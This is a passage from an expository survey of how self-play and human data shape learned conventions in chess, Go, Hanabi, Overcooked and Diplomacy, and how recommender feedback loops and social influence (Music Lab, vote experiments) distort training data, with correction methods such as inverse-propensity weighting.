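| Nf6 | 5.5% | 92.8% | 88.9% | 7.7% |
| a6 | 89.2% | 2.0% | 4.6% | 85.8% |

The rules and training method were the same each time, but two runs settled on one move and two on the other. Someone who had seen only the first run might have concluded that a6 was far better. Self-play removed human habits but introduced new arbitrary preferences.

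Feedback between the search and the network is a likely cause. The search tries moves more often if the network gives them a high probability, and the network then learns to favour the moves that the search tried most. A move that starts with a slight lead over an equally good one can therefore end up being chosen much more often. This does little harm in chess, because both moves work well against any opponent, but it matters more in games where separately trained partners must coordinate.

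A self-play program's estimate of the chance of winning after a move is therefore a better guide to the move's value than how often the program plays it. A researcher using KataGo's self-taught network to judge whether professionals abandoned a move for good reason should compare the estimated results of the old and new moves, because the network's preference for one of them could be an accident of training.

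### Teaching AlphaZero's ideas to grandmasters

Voting can't find a good move that nobody in the data plays, and Zhang and colleagues say their results are not evidence of solutions beyond those of human experts. Training on game results can find such moves. In *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025) tested whether people could learn from such moves.

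Researchers compared the continuations that AlphaZero chose with worse ones it had considered, and looked for directions in the network's activations that separated the two. They treated each direction as a candidate concept, and kept it only if it could help a weaker version of AlphaZero solve new positions and if it fitted the patterns in AlphaZero's games better than those in human games.

Four grandmasters, all current or former world champions, then tried to solve positions that illustrated these concepts. They studied AlphaZero's solutions and tried new positions based on the same concepts.

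| Grandmaster | Solved before | Solved after |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |

In one position, a grandmaster developed a bishop to a natural central square. AlphaZero first moved the bishop further forward, which provoked Black into advancing a pawn, and then retreated the bishop to the square the grandmaster had chosen. The pawn's advance weakened Black's king, though the detour seemed to waste time. In one continuation, White could then give up the queen for a knight and a bishop and have the better position. The same sacrifice would lose if the pawn had not advanced.

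All four grandmasters improved, and together they went from solving 25% of the positions to 47%. This is encouraging but not strong evidence that they learned the concepts. The study had no comparison group, the second set of positions may have been easier, and the first round may have taught the grandmasters to look for strange moves. The study also scored answers by whether they matched AlphaZero's, so a grandmaster who had only picked up its style would have scored better too. The individual positions are more convincing because anyone can analyze them to check whether the unusual move works.

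Self-play programs also have weaknesses. *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap* (Schut, Tomašev and colleagues, 2023), an earlier version of the study, cites work by Lan and colleagues showing that AlphaZero may be vulnerable to adversarial perturbations, which are small changes to a network's input designed to make it go wrong. Training on results corrects mistakes only in positions that the program's own games reach, or in similar ones. AlphaGo Zero's developers added random noise to its choices so that it would try unusual moves, but no amount of self-play covers every position. A program can therefore be very strong in ordinary games and still make serious errors in positions that neither it nor a sensible opponent would normally produce.

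### Best play and human play

AlphaGo Zero and ChessFormer provide evidence about different players' results. A move's value depends on who plays the rest of the game. Its value *under best play* is the result if both sides play perfectly from then on. Its value *under human play* is the average result if people of a certain strength continue the game.

Suppose one move wins by force if the player then finds five difficult moves in a row, but any mistake loses. Another move leads to a simple position in which the player scores 55% on average. A player who finds each difficult move 80% of the time will find all five 33% of the time, and should choose the simple position. A player who finds each one 98% of the time will find all five 90% of the time, and should choose the forced win.

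Narayanan, Panjwani and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Human Performance with Value-Aware Interventions*, measured how much this matters in chess. They trained a network on 256 million positions from Lichess games to predict the moves players of a given rating would make and how their games would end. In each test position, they compared Stockfish's move with the move predicted to give the best result if people of that rating played on. They then had the network simulate the rest of the game.

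With one such intervention per game, players rated 800 had a win rate more than two percentage points higher with the move chosen for human play than with Stockfish's move. For players rated 2400, the difference was about 0.3 points. Some of this advantage may come from the method, because the same network chose the moves and simulated the players. When interventions were frequent enough, Stockfish's moves did better, because the player's follow-up moves were then more like an engine's.

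In an experiment that avoided part of this problem, 20 people took over after the recommended move and played on against the network, for 600 games in total. Below a rating of 2000, they did significantly better after the moves chosen for human play, by more than 35 percentage points in the weakest group. At the highest ratings there was no difference, although the network had predicted a gap of at least 20 points at every level. Narayanan and colleagues had picked positions where the network predicted a large gap, so the results show that such positions exist but not how large the effect is in ordinary games.

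Even AlphaGo's value network doesn't directly measure value under perfect play. Silver and colleagues explain that this would have been ideal, but they had to settle for the results of their strongest self-play network. A program that strong may usually get results close to those of perfect play, but beginners' results can be very different, so a popular move that a superhuman program rejects isn't necessarily a mistake for the people who play it.

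The same distinction makes it harder to test whether a preference is a convention. Nf6 and a6 may be equally good for AlphaZero while one of them is easier for a club player to handle. If club players prefer that move, their preference would look arbitrary by a superhuman program's evaluation, even though the move gives them better results.

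## Games in which the convention is part of the value

Separate training runs of AlphaZero came to prefer different replies in the Ruy Lopez, which hardly matters in chess. Self-play also produces arbitrary preferences in cooperative games, where they can hurt performance because a move that is excellent with one partner may be worthless with another.

### Opponents and partners

Chess and Go are *zero-sum* games, in which one player's gain is the other's loss. If self-play converges, it reaches a *Nash equilibrium*, a set of strategies such that no player could do better by changing only their own. Lerer and Peysakhovich (2018), in *Learning Existing Social Conventions via Observationally Augmented Self-Play*, explain why this is enough to play well against an unfamiliar opponent in a two-player zero-sum game. Every equilibrium strategy guarantees the best possible worst-case result, and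 the opponent's mistakes can only improve on it. AlphaGo Zero could therefore train against itself and still beat programs it had never played.

Suppose two cars meet on a narrow road, and each driver must keep left or keep right. They pass safely, and each driver gets a payoff of 1, only if both make the same choice.

| | Other driver keeps left | Other driver keeps right |
|---|---|---|
| **Keep left** | 1 each | 0 each |
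| **Keep right** | 0 each | 1 each |

Let *p* be the probability that a program keeps left. When it plays against itself, keeping left scores *p* on average and keeping right scores 1 − *p*. Self-play makes the higher-scoring option more likely, so a program that starts at 51% left ends up always keeping left, and one that starts at 49% ends up always keeping right. Each program then scores 1, the maximum, with a copy of itself, so more self-play wouldn't reveal that the two score 0 with each other.

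### Adding a few observations to self-play

A single record of a local driver would be enough to choose between the two programs. Lerer and Peysakhovich tested this idea in more complicated games, where a program has to join a group that already has a convention. The program trains by self-play but also receives a few records of what group members did. Its training maximises

reward in self-play + λ Σ log *p*(*a* | *s*),

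where the second term is behaviour cloning on those records and λ sets its weight. The group consisted of other programs, which stood in for people.

In one game, ten cars moved around a grid, earning 1 point for each destination they reached and losing 5 for hitting another car. In each of 20 training runs, self-play settled on one of two conventions, driving on the left or driving on the right. A car trained under one convention did badly among nine trained under the other. Twenty observations, two for each car, were enough to guide self-play to the group's side of the road. The cars learned the rest of driving through self-play, since behaviour cloning on the same 20 observations didn't produce a competent driver.

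In another game, a speaker told a listener which of three landmarks to approach, using any of 20 symbols. That allows 20 × 19 × 18 = 6,840 different languages, and a speaker and a listener from separately trained pairs couldn't communicate. Adding observations to the training fixed this too. Behaviour cloning alone was enough for the speaker, which only had to match landmarks with symbols, but it failed badly for the listener, which also had to navigate.

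The third game was a stag hunt. A plant was worth 1 to whoever reached it, and a stag was worth 5 to each player if both reached it together. A program trained by self-play alone never learned to hunt, because early in training its partner rarely joined it at the stag. When the program also trained on a moderate number of observations of hunters, it often learned to hunt. The observations led it to the convention its partner followed, which was also better than the one it would have found by itself.

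### Overcooked

Lerer and Peysakhovich assumed that the group was already playing an equilibrium, but people make mistakes and change their minds. Carroll, Shah and colleagues dropped this assumption in *On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination* (2019). They built a simplified version of the video game *Overcooked*, in which two cooks put onions in a pot, wait for the soup and serve it. They recorded about 16 games between people in each of five kitchens and used behaviour cloning to train two models of human players on separate halves of the records. One model served as a training partner for a program that learned from its score. The other stood in for an unfamiliar person when the researchers tested the programs.

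Self-play programs scored very well with copies of themselves but struggled to match a plain imitator when paired with the stand-in. The program trained with the human model did better than both. Carroll and colleagues then recruited 60 people, each of whom played in all five kitchens with one type of program. The program trained with the human model beat the self-play methods in three kitchens and roughly matched the better of them in the other two. Its overall advantage was statistically significant after the researchers removed games in which people were mostly testing or obstructing the program. With those games included, its advantage over ordinary self-play fell just short of significance (*p* = 0.06).

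In a ring-shaped kitchen, the self-play cooks usually relied on everyone moving in one direction during a given task. People went either way, so the two kept colliding until the person gave in. The program had learned a convention for a situation in which people had no fixed one. *Diverse Conventions for Human-AI Collaboration* (2023) reports a similar lack of a fixed convention among 25 people playing in the same kitchen. Only 2,349 of 5,000 observations from their games matched a specific convention with a probability above 50%.

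Some human choices that look like conventions are preferences that the game's score leaves out. *Learning Zero-Shot Cooperation with Humans, Assuming Humans Are Biased* (2023) gives the example of a player who dislikes onions and cooks only tomato soup. A program that had trained with score-maximising partners, which followed different conventions but did not dislike onions, added onions to this player's soup and made it worthless.

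### Hanabi

Hanabi is a cooperative card game in which players can see everyone's cards except their own. They build a stack in each of five colours, in numerical order, for a maximum of 25 points. A player can use one of a limited supply of hints to point out all of a partner's cards of one colour or number. Good players also agree on extra meanings for certain hints, such as "play this card".

In *"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination*, Hu, Lerer and colleagues (2020) trained 12 programs with each of four methods. They compared how well each program scored when playing with its training partner and when playing with programs trained separately by the same method.

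| Training method | Score with training partner | Score with separately trained partners |
|---|---|---|
| Self-play | 23.97 | 2.52 |
| Self-play with Other-Play | 23.93 | 15.32 |
| Self-play with an extra prediction task | 24.09 | 17.65 |
| Self-play with both | 24.06 | 22.07 |

Scores in the first column hardly differ between methods, so only the second column shows how much each score depends on private agreements. In one mismatched pair, a player hinted a colour to mean "discard your first card", and its partner took it to mean "play your second card".

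Other-Play prevents many such agreements by changing the objective. If *J* is the score when two strategies π₁ and π₂ play together, ordinary self-play maximises *J*(π₁, π₂). Other-Play maximises the average of

*J*(π₁, φ(π₂))

over random relabellings φ of things that the rules treat alike. In Hanabi these are the colours, so what one player sees as blue, the other may see as red. "Blue means discard" then fails during training, while a hint that simply shows which cards share a colour still works. The extra prediction task, in which the program estimates whether each of its cards is playable, also encourages it to rely on what hints literally say.

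Hu and colleagues illustrate the idea with ten levers. Two strangers each pull one lever and get paid only if they pull the same one. Nine of the levers pay 1 and the tenth pays 0.9. Self-play settles on one of the nine, and strangers who each choose among those nine at random get 0.11 on average. Other-Play chooses the tenth, because it is the only lever a stranger can single out, and gets 0.9.

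This works because the tenth lever is nearly as good as the others. The narrow road has no such fallback, and if training swaps left and right at random, every strategy scores 0.5. Other-Play can avoid making an arbitrary choice, but it can't identify which one people have made. It also needs to be given the relabellings that leave the game unchanged. Cui, Hu and colleagues (2022), in *K-level Reasoning for Zero-Shot Coordination in Hanabi*, note that these are computationally hard to find. They got competitive results without them by training a sequence of players, each of which learns to play well with the one before it.

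Twenty members of a board game club then each played one game with an Other-Play program and one with a self-play program. They averaged 15.75 points with the first and 9.15 with the second. The self-play program still played well with separately trained programs that differed only in their random starting point, scoring 20.99. Programs can therefore agree on a way of playing that people don't understand, perhaps because the programs share a design. Agreement between training runs is weaker evidence of value when the runs have so much in common.

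### Diplomacy without human data

In Diplomacy, seven players compete for 34 supply centres on a map of Europe. Each turn they secretly write orders for their units and reveal them at the same time. A unit can support another player's attack, but only if the supporting order exactly matches the attack. Players need allies to make progress, although only one player can win outright. In the "no-press" version they can't talk, so they have to anticipate each other's orders.

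*No-Press Diplomacy from Scratch* (2021) introduced DORA, which learned Diplomacy by self-play without human data. In a two-player version, DORA beat top human players, averaging a score of 87% over 26 games. Even in that version, the guarantee of self-play held only approximately, since a program trained specifically to exploit DORA won about 90% of its games against it.

The seven-player results were very different. If all players are equally good, each should score about 14.3%. SearchBot, by Gray, Lerer and colleagues (2021), combines imitation of human players with search, and it ranked in the top 2% of players on a popular Diplomacy website. One DORA playing against six copies of SearchBot scored 11.0%, while one SearchBot playing against six DORAs scored only 1.1%. DORA's strategy was therefore very strong when most of the other players shared it, but mediocre when they behaved more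 like people.

DORA's strategy was also partly arbitrary. Researchers trained a second DORA in the same way from a different random start, and a single copy of either version scored between 3% and 8% when it played against six copies of the other. The training method was the same for the two-player and seven-player games, but the seven-player game required the players to coordinate.

### Staying close to human play

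One way to combine human conventions with better play is to penalise a program for departing from what people do. Jacob, Wu and colleagues (2021), in *Modeling Strong and Human-Like Gameplay with KL-Regularized Search*, had each player maximise

*U* = expected payoff − λ *D*(π, τ),

where π is the player's strategy, τ is a network trained to imitate people, and *D* measures how far π departs from τ. The measure is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, Σ π(*a*) log(π(*a*)/τ(*a*)). It is zero when the two are identical and large when π favours moves that people rarely make. With a large λ the program plays almost exactly like the imitator, and with a small λ it mostly pursues payoff.

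If the other players' behaviour is fixed and move *a* has expected payoff *Q*(*a*), the best strategy is

π(*a*) ∝ τ(*a*) exp(*Q*(*a*)/λ).

This is the softmax model with β = 1/λ, with each move's weight multiplied by how often people choose it. Suppose people choose A 90% of the time and B 10%. If the moves have equal value, the program keeps those proportions whatever λ is. If B is worth 0.2 more, the program chooses B 12% of the time with λ = 1, 45% with λ = 0.1, and almost always with λ = 0.01. For a given λ, human habit has less influence as the difference in value grows.

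In a coordination game, λ also affects the payoffs, because it changes what the other players do. Suppose people keep left 90% of the time on the narrow road, and every simulated driver follows the formula. With λ = 1, the only self-consistent result is that drivers keep left about 96% of the time. With λ = 0.1, there are two stable results: nearly everyone keeps left, or nearly everyone keeps right. Planning can therefore settle on a convention that nobody uses if λ is too small, while the program repeats people's mistakes if λ is too large.

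#### Chess and Go

AlphaGo's search already works approximately like this, because it favours moves that its policy network rates as likely. Jacob and colleagues used networks trained on human games as the policy network and varied how strongly the search favoured their likely moves. At the best setting, the Maia version trained on players rated 1900 matched human moves 54.3% of the time, up from 53.2% without search. A Go network trained on professional games improved from 57.8% to 58.5%, while the Maia version trained on players rated 1100 gained only 0.2 points. When the search favoured the networks' likely moves least, it made every network less accurate.

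Some settings won more than 90% of games against the original network and also predicted people's moves better than it did. Strong players look ahead, and a network that only imitates their moves doesn't fully reproduce the results of looking ahead. Estimating which moves work therefore helps predict what these players will choose.

#### Diplomacy with human data

In no-press Diplomacy, planning with a penalty for departing from human play (λ = 0.1) predicted human orders about as accurately as pure imitation and scored 1.4 times as much against six imitators. With a smaller penalty (λ = 0.001), it scored slightly higher than search with no penalty and predicted human orders more accurately. The small penalty made the program stronger, at least among players who resembled humans.

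In *Mastering the Game of No-Press Diplomacy via Human-Regularized Reinforcement Learning and Planning*, Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues (2022) then used this kind of planning throughout self-play. Their program, Diplodocus, models the other players with a range of values of λ but uses a low value for its own moves. It can therefore anticipate human play without copying people's weaker choices. The researchers entered two versions in a 200-game tournament with 62 people, along with DORA and BRBot, a program trained to do as well as possible against programs that imitate people. Each game had one program and six people.

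| Program | Average score | Rank among 43 regular participants |
|---|---|---|
| Diplodocus-High | 27% | 1 |
| Diplodocus-Low | 26% | 3 |
| BRBot | 23% | 6 |
| DORA | 13% | 32 |

The standard errors are three or four percentage points, so the tournament doesn't prove that Diplodocus is better than the best people, or even clearly better than BRBot. The gap between Diplodocus and DORA is much harder to attribute to luck.

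Starting from human play isn't enough if later training can move away from it. Bakhtin and colleagues also tested a program that started with networks trained on human games and then improved by ordinary self-play. It got worse at predicting human moves as training continued. Against a varied group of programs, it scored 15%, compared with 13% for DORA and 28% to 29% for the two versions of Diplodocus.

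The full game of Diplomacy adds private negotiation, which depends on a much larger convention, the players' language. A program that learned to communicate only by self-play would almost certainly not speak English. *Human-level play in the game of Diplomacy* (Bakhtin, Brown and colleagues, 2022) describes Cicero, which learned to write messages from about 40,000 human games with dialogue. A planning module chose Cicero's moves, and the language model wrote messages to fit the plan. The planning module used the formula above, with a smaller λ for Cicero's own moves than for its predictions of other players. Messages from other players changed the imitation network's predictions, so Cicero treated support as more likely when a player had promised it, unless that player would benefit from breaking the promise.

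In 40 anonymous online games, Cicero's average score was 25.8%, compared with 12.4% for its 82 human opponents, and it ranked in the top 10% of participants who had played more than one game. Cicero also had a language model, message filters and many other components, so the result doesn't show how much the penalty for departing from human play contributed. The no-press experiments are better evidence of the penalty's effect.

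### Conventions among language models

Groups of language models may also develop conventions of their own. Researchers study this with the *naming game*, in which randomly paired players each choose a word and get a reward if the words match or a penalty if they don't. Players have no incentive to make the whole group agree, but a shared word can spread from pair to pair. Ashery and colleagues had language models play this game and concluded that conventions emerged spontaneously (*Emergent social conventions and collective bias in LLM populations*, 2024).

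In *Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage*, Barrie and Törnberg (2025) object that the models may have recognised the game from their training data and reproduced its well-known outcome. They also point out that when two players match, they drop every word except the matching one, which makes agreement more likely in later rounds. In *Reply to "Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage"* (2025), the original researchers accept that contamination can be a problem but argue that it doesn't rule out genuine group dynamics, and that these dynamics differ between models.

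Barrie and Törnberg's objection is a good reason to doubt that the models invented the practice of agreeing, but a weaker reason to doubt that the resulting word is a convention. Even if a player has read that naming games end in agreement, it can't use that to predict which word this particular group will choose. Wherever the tendency to agree came from, a word earns a reward only if the partner uses it too.

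Such a convention can also change without any option becoming better. According to Ashery and colleagues, theoretical models suggest that a committed minority of between 10% and 40% can overturn an established convention, and controlled experiments with people support a threshold of about 25%. Real-world estimates vary far more, and some are as low as 0.3%. A model trained on records from before the change would keep choosing the old option after it had stopped working.

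### Unfamiliar human partners

Carroll and colleagues suggested in 2019 that self-play might work better if one program had to learn many kitchens, because it would need more general ways of coordinating. Zhang and Liang (2026) support this in *Unifying Partner and Environment Diversity to Improve Human-AI Coordination*. They report that training a single self-play program across many environments helps it work with new people and in new places. Their method, which varies both the environments and the simulated partners, outperformed the others they compared. The program's internal representation also contained information about how skilled its partner was.

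Kang, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Shaping Zero-Shot Coordination via State Blocking*, found that training a program with a greater variety of partners often isn't enough for it to coordinate well with new ones. They instead block some of the game's states during training, which exposes the program to many kinds of imperfect play, and they report strong results with human partners.

A different approach is to give partners common ground that doesn't depend on training together. In *Grounded Joint-Attention Other-Play for Zero-Shot Coordination*, Benintendi, Ruhdorfer and colleagues (2026) encourage programs to direct their attention to the same conspicuous objects. Their programs coordinated better with unknown partners than programs that only avoided arbitrary choices. People do something similar when they get separated from a friend in an unfamiliar city and go to the most famous landmark.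 This can help when one option stands out, but neither side of a road does, so a program that has to drive still needs to observe local drivers or have data about them.

### Whose payoff the model has learned

DORA's estimates of the value of its options were reasonable for the games it trained on but inaccurate in games with people, because they didn't account for human conventions. For example, an attack that needs an ally's support is a good move only if the ally sends the matching order, and a human ally who expects a different attack won't send it.

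In chess, a move's value under best play is the same whoever is playing. Moves in seven-player Diplomacy have no such single value, because the game has many equilibria and a move that is best in one may fail in another. Leaving out human games was a way to remove human habits from a Go program, but in Diplomacy it also removes information about what the moves are worth.

But human conventions may not be the best ones available. A newcomer to a group that only gathers plants should gather plants too, because hunting a stag alone earns nothing. Yet everyone would do better if they all hunted. A model that learned from this group to prefer plants would be right about what the newcomer should do but not about what the group should do. The same distinction applies to rules that serve no direct purpose, which a newcomer may still have good reason to follow. Records of the group's choices can show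 which convention it has, but judging whether another would be better requires estimating what would happen if everyone switched.

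## What recommender systems learn from clicks and purchases

Chess and Diplomacy players can see all their options, but an online shopper sees only a few of the thousands or millions of items on a site. Those few usually come from a *recommender system*, a program that predicts which items each user will choose and displays them prominently. It learns from records of earlier choices, many of which people made from its own recommendations. What people were shown therefore influences the data much more than it does in board games.

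### From display to training data

Suppose a music site puts a song twelfth in a listener's list. She may stop scrolling before she reaches it. If she sees it, she decides whether to play it based only on the title, the artist's name and perhaps a play count. Once she has heard some of it, she can judge the music and save the song or skip it. The site logs what she did and trains the next version of the recommender on the log.

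A music service's log of what a listener plays depends on more than her taste. A song's position in the list affects whether she sees it, and its play count may lead her to play it because others did. She may also click by accident. If she doesn't play the song, the log may not show whether she rejected it or never saw it.

A common way to turn such logs into recommendations is *matrix factorisation*, which represents every user and item by a short list of numbers. The system scores a song for a listener by multiplying their two lists entry by entry and adding the results. If the listener's numbers are 0.9 and 0.1, a song with 0.8 and 0.2 scores 0.74, and a song with 0.1 and 0.9 scores 0.18. Training adjusts the numbers until the scores roughly match the table of who chose what. The numbers may end up standing for something like jazz and metal. But training raises a song's score when it gets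 more plays, whether people play it because they like it or because it is at the top of the page.

### The Music Lab experiment

Ordinary sales records contain only one history, so they can't show whether a hit would still have succeeded if the first few buyers had chosen differently. Salganik, Dodds and Watts (2006), in *Experimental Study of Inequality and Unpredictability in an Artificial Cultural Market*, avoided this limit by running several histories in parallel. On their website, Music Lab, 14,341 people, mostly teenagers and young adults, could play, rate and download 48 songs by unknown bands.

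The site randomly assigned a fifth of the participants to an independent group, who saw nothing about anyone else's choices. It divided the rest among eight "worlds", where they could see how often earlier participants in the same world had downloaded each song. Every song started with zero downloads in every world. Salganik and colleagues ran the experiment twice with different people, and each run had about 700 participants in each world and 1,400 in the independent group.

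In the first run, the site showed the songs in a grid, in a new random order for each participant. In the second, it showed them in a single column, and in the eight worlds it put the most downloaded songs first. The first run therefore tested the effect of the download counts alone, while the second also gave popular songs more exposure.

The table shows results from both runs, as given in *Quantifying Social Influence in an Online Cultural Market* (Krumme, Cebrian and colleagues, 2012), which reanalysed the data. The Gini coefficient measures how unequally downloads are spread, from 0 if all songs get the same number to close to 1 if a single song gets nearly all of them.

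| | Grid, random order | Column, most downloaded first |
|---|---|---|
| Gini coefficient, independent group | 0.25 | 0.20 |
| Gini coefficient, average of the eight worlds | 0.35 | 0.51 |
| Average gap in a song's share of downloads, between halves of the independent group | 0.5 points | 0.4 points |
| Average gap in a song's share of downloads, between two worlds | 0.8 points | 1.3 points |

When people could see the download counts, the hits became bigger and harder to predict. With 48 songs, the average share of downloads is 2.1%, so a typical gap of 1.3 percentage points in a song's share between worlds is large. Cornell Alumni Magazine quotes Watts on one song that came first in one world and fortieth in another.

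Quality still affected a song's success. The researchers measured quality by a song's share of downloads in the independent group. Songs that did best there rarely flopped in the eight worlds, and songs that did worst rarely became hits, but almost any result was possible for the rest. A recommender trained on one world's downloads might therefore predict that world's next downloads well but rank many songs wrongly for the other seven, even though all eight had the same songs and similar listeners.

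Krumme and colleagues conclude that the counts influenced which songs people played but not whether they downloaded a song once they had heard it. Participants had to choose what to play before they could judge any music, and they played fewer than four songs on average, with more than half playing one or none. If Krumme and colleagues are right, downloads per play would be a much better guide to quality than total downloads.

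Their direct evidence does not fully support this conclusion. A song's chance of being played was almost unrelated to its chance of being downloaded once played (*R*² = 0.012), but these figures come from the independent group, who never saw any counts. Their simulation, in which counts affected only which songs people played, is better support. It came close to the real inequality in the column version, with a Gini coefficient of 0.52 against the real 0.51.

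### Randomised votes on comments

Other people's opinions can also affect how people rate something they are already looking at. *Social Influence Bias* (Muchnik, Aral and Taylor, 2013) tested this on a news site where users vote comments up or down. The experiment lasted five months and covered 101,281 comments, according to MIT News. The researchers randomly gave new comments an up-vote, a down-vote or no vote, so the three groups should have been equally good on average.

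In one experiment, the next person to see a comment was 32% more likely to vote it up if it had started with an artificial up-vote. By the end, these comments had ratings 25% higher on average. Artificial down-votes attracted more down-votes, but even more up-votes from people who seemed to be correcting them. *A Cultural Evolution Approach to Digital Media* notes that the net effect of the down-votes was slightly positive and not statistically significant.

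One early vote can give two equally good comments quite different ratings in a training set. The researchers attribute the effect partly to changes of opinion and partly to turnout, because comments given an artificial vote, up or down, attracted more votes overall. Early up-votes snowballed for stories about politics, business, and culture and society, but not for economics, IT or general news.

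### Retraining on a system's own recommendations

A recommender can turn an arbitrary early ranking into a lasting one. Suppose two songs are equally good, but the initial ranking puts the first where 80% of users see it and the second where only 10% do. If one in five people who see either song plays it, then out of 100 users, 16 play the first and 2 play the second. A system that ranks songs by plays will keep them in that order, and the new plays used in each retraining will seem to confirm it.

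Chaney, Stewart and Engelhardt (2017), in *How Algorithmic Confounding in Recommendation Systems Increases Homogeneity and Decreases Utility*, simulated this loop with 100 users whose tastes never changed. Each user knew roughly how much they would enjoy each item, and chose the one with the highest value of

(expected enjoyment) × *n*^−0.8,

where *n* is the item's place in the user's list. The second factor is 1 for the top item and about 0.16 for the tenth, so a user would pick the tenth item over the top one only if it was more than six times as enjoyable.

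When the researchers trained a recommender only once, similar users' choices temporarily became slightly more alike. When they retrained it at every step, similar users' choices overlapped more than they would have with ideal recommendations, and the extra overlap did not increase their enjoyment. Ranking items by overall popularity made choices across the whole community most alike. Users who lost the most enjoyment tended to be those whose choices had become most like their nearest neighbour's.

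The simulated users never copied each other, so their choices agreed because of exposure alone, not fashion. In the log, that agreement would look like shared taste. Real users would presumably copy each other too. They might also get tired of what the site offers and look elsewhere, which the simulation mostly leaves out.

The loop also distorts comparisons between recommenders. *The Simpson's Paradox in the Offline Evaluation of Recommendation Systems* (2021) points out that if a site promotes popular items, its log contains many clicks on them. A new recommender that favours the same items will predict the log well, whether or not users would be happier with it.

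How strongly a feedback loop concentrates demand depends on the system and the market. In *The Diversity Paradox revisited*, Barlacchi, Lalli and colleagues (2026) used real Amazon purchases and Last.fm listening histories to simulate two years of choices, with the recommender systems retrained regularly. On the Amazon data, the Gini coefficient of demand rose from 0.71 when users ignored one system's recommendations to 0.95 when they always followed them. On the Last.fm data, the changes were much smaller, and a method that recommends items similar to a user's earlier choices brought new listeners to niche music.

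Barlacchi and colleagues also found that each user's consumption became less varied over time, but this happened at every level of reliance on recommendations they tested, including none. Their simulation assumed that when users chose for themselves, 80% of the items they considered were already popular or ones they had often chosen before. That assumption may explain as much of the narrowing as the recommender does.

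#### A field experiment

A feedback loop can also hide what people like. Luo, Yao and Zhang (2026), in *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions*, studied a campaign meant to reduce late-night viewing on a large short-video platform. Between 1 and 5 a.m., the platform boosted videos of celebrities encouraging viewers to rest, but only for randomly assigned users. These users' late-night use rose by 14.75% and their overall use by 2.18%. Use remained higher for several weeks after the boost ended.

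Luo and colleagues' explanation is that the recommender had underestimated some users' interest in celebrities. It rarely showed them celebrity videos, so they had few chances to click on any, and their few clicks weren't enough to change its estimate. The campaign showed them such videos, they responded, and the recommender learned from the response.

Random assignment provides convincing evidence that the campaign increased use. The recommender's learning is a less certain cause of the lasting part of the increase, because users might have discovered celebrities they liked and looked for more. To support the learning explanation, Luo and colleagues cite changes in the content of users' feeds and differences between users who had previously seen more celebrity content and those who had seen less.

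### Correcting for exposure

If a log records where each item appeared, a researcher can correct for some of the effect of exposure. The usual starting point is the *examination model*, which assumes that people click on an item only if they see it and find it appealing:

probability of a click = probability of seeing the position × appeal,

where appeal is the chance that someone who sees the item clicks on it. Suppose song A appeared 100 times in a position that people see 80% of the time, and got 16 clicks. Song B appeared 100 times in a position that people see 10% of the time, and got 4 clicks. Then

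appeal of A = 0.16 / 0.80 = 0.20

appeal of B = 0.04 / 0.10 = 0.40.

A got four times as many clicks, but B is twice as appealing to the people who see it.

*Inverse-propensity weighting* applies the same correction to individual clicks. It counts each click as 1 divided by the propensity, which is the probability that the user saw the item. A click on A counts as 1/0.8 = 1.25 and a click on B as 1/0.1 = 10, so the weighted totals are 20 and 40. Each click on B also represents about nine similar people who would have clicked but never saw the song. In training, a recommender can multiply each click's contribution to the loss by the same weight. In a preliminary test, Chaney and colleagues found that weighting could increase users' enjoyment while making their choices less alike.

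A site can measure how often people look at each position by shuffling its list. Good and bad songs then appear equally often in every position, so any difference in clicks comes from position. If the top position gets eight times as many clicks as a lower one, people look at it eight times as often. Krumme and colleagues used data from Music Lab's independent group this way, because those participants saw the songs in random order. In the single-column layout, these participants were more likely to play the songs near the top and the last song.

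Shuffling the songs shows only how often people look at one position relative to another. If people look at every position half as often as the researcher thinks, the same clicks mean that every song is twice as appealing as estimated. This error doesn't change the songs' ranking, but it does affect predictions of how many people would click on one.

The correction is also noisy when people rarely see an item. With 100 displays each, chance variation in the number of clicks gives a standard error of about 0.05 for A's appeal and 0.20 for B's, so B's apparent lead could easily be luck. With 10,000 displays each, the errors would be a tenth as large. Engineers often cap the weights to reduce this noise, but caps bring back some of the original bias. If each click counted for at most 5, B's estimated appeal would fall to 0.20, the same as A's. An item that nobody sees has no clicks to weight.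 The platform in Luo and colleagues' study had a milder form of this problem and needed a deliberate boost to get the missing data.

#### Why the correction leaves fashion in place

The examination model treats a click as two steps, seeing an item and choosing it, and corrects only for the first. Suppose two equally good songs are in positions that 80% of people see, but one displays a count of 500 downloads and the other a count of 5. Because of these counts, 30% of the people who see the first song click on it, compared with 10% for the second, so the songs get 24 and 8 clicks per 100 displays. Weighting the clicks to correct for position gives the songs an appeal of 0.30 and 0.10, which is right for people who can see the counts. If the site hid the counts, both songs might have an appeal of 0.20.

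In the model with a social term, weighting doesn't separate an option's utility from the influence of other people's choices. To separate them, the site would still have to randomise who sees the counts, as Music Lab did.

Position can cause a similar problem. Some people may trust the site's ranking and click on the top song more readily than if they had noticed it further down. In the examination model, position affects only what people see, so the extra clicks would raise its estimate of either the position's visibility or the song's appeal.

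### When popularity is worth keeping

Items are often popular because people like them, so penalising all popular items can discard information about what people prefer. Suppose a site gives two songs equal exposure without displaying download counts, and 50% of listeners download one and 25% the other. The first song gets twice as many downloads because people prefer it. A system that divided each song's score by its number of downloads would treat the two as equally good.

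Music Lab itself measured a song's quality by its popularity among people who couldn't see each other's choices. Popularity became less reliable only when the site showed it to the people choosing, and even less reliable when the site also ordered the songs by it.

Social influence can help people find good songs. Krumme and colleagues extended their simulation of the column version from 2,500 plays to 100,000. Downloads rose from about 39 to 51 per 100 plays, because listeners increasingly tried songs they then wanted to keep. But luck still mattered. A song's share still differed by an average of 0.83 points between two worlds, whereas this difference almost disappeared when the counts were hidden.

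*Leading the Herd astray* reports a later experiment with 12,207 participants, in which researchers reversed the songs' true popularity so that unpopular songs appeared to be hits. For most songs, the false popularity became real over time, but the best songs eventually recovered. *Self Correcting Dynamics in Social Influence Processes* argues more generally that a better option can recover from a minority position despite social influence. The speed of recovery matters in practice because a new song may have only a few weeks before the site stops recommending it.

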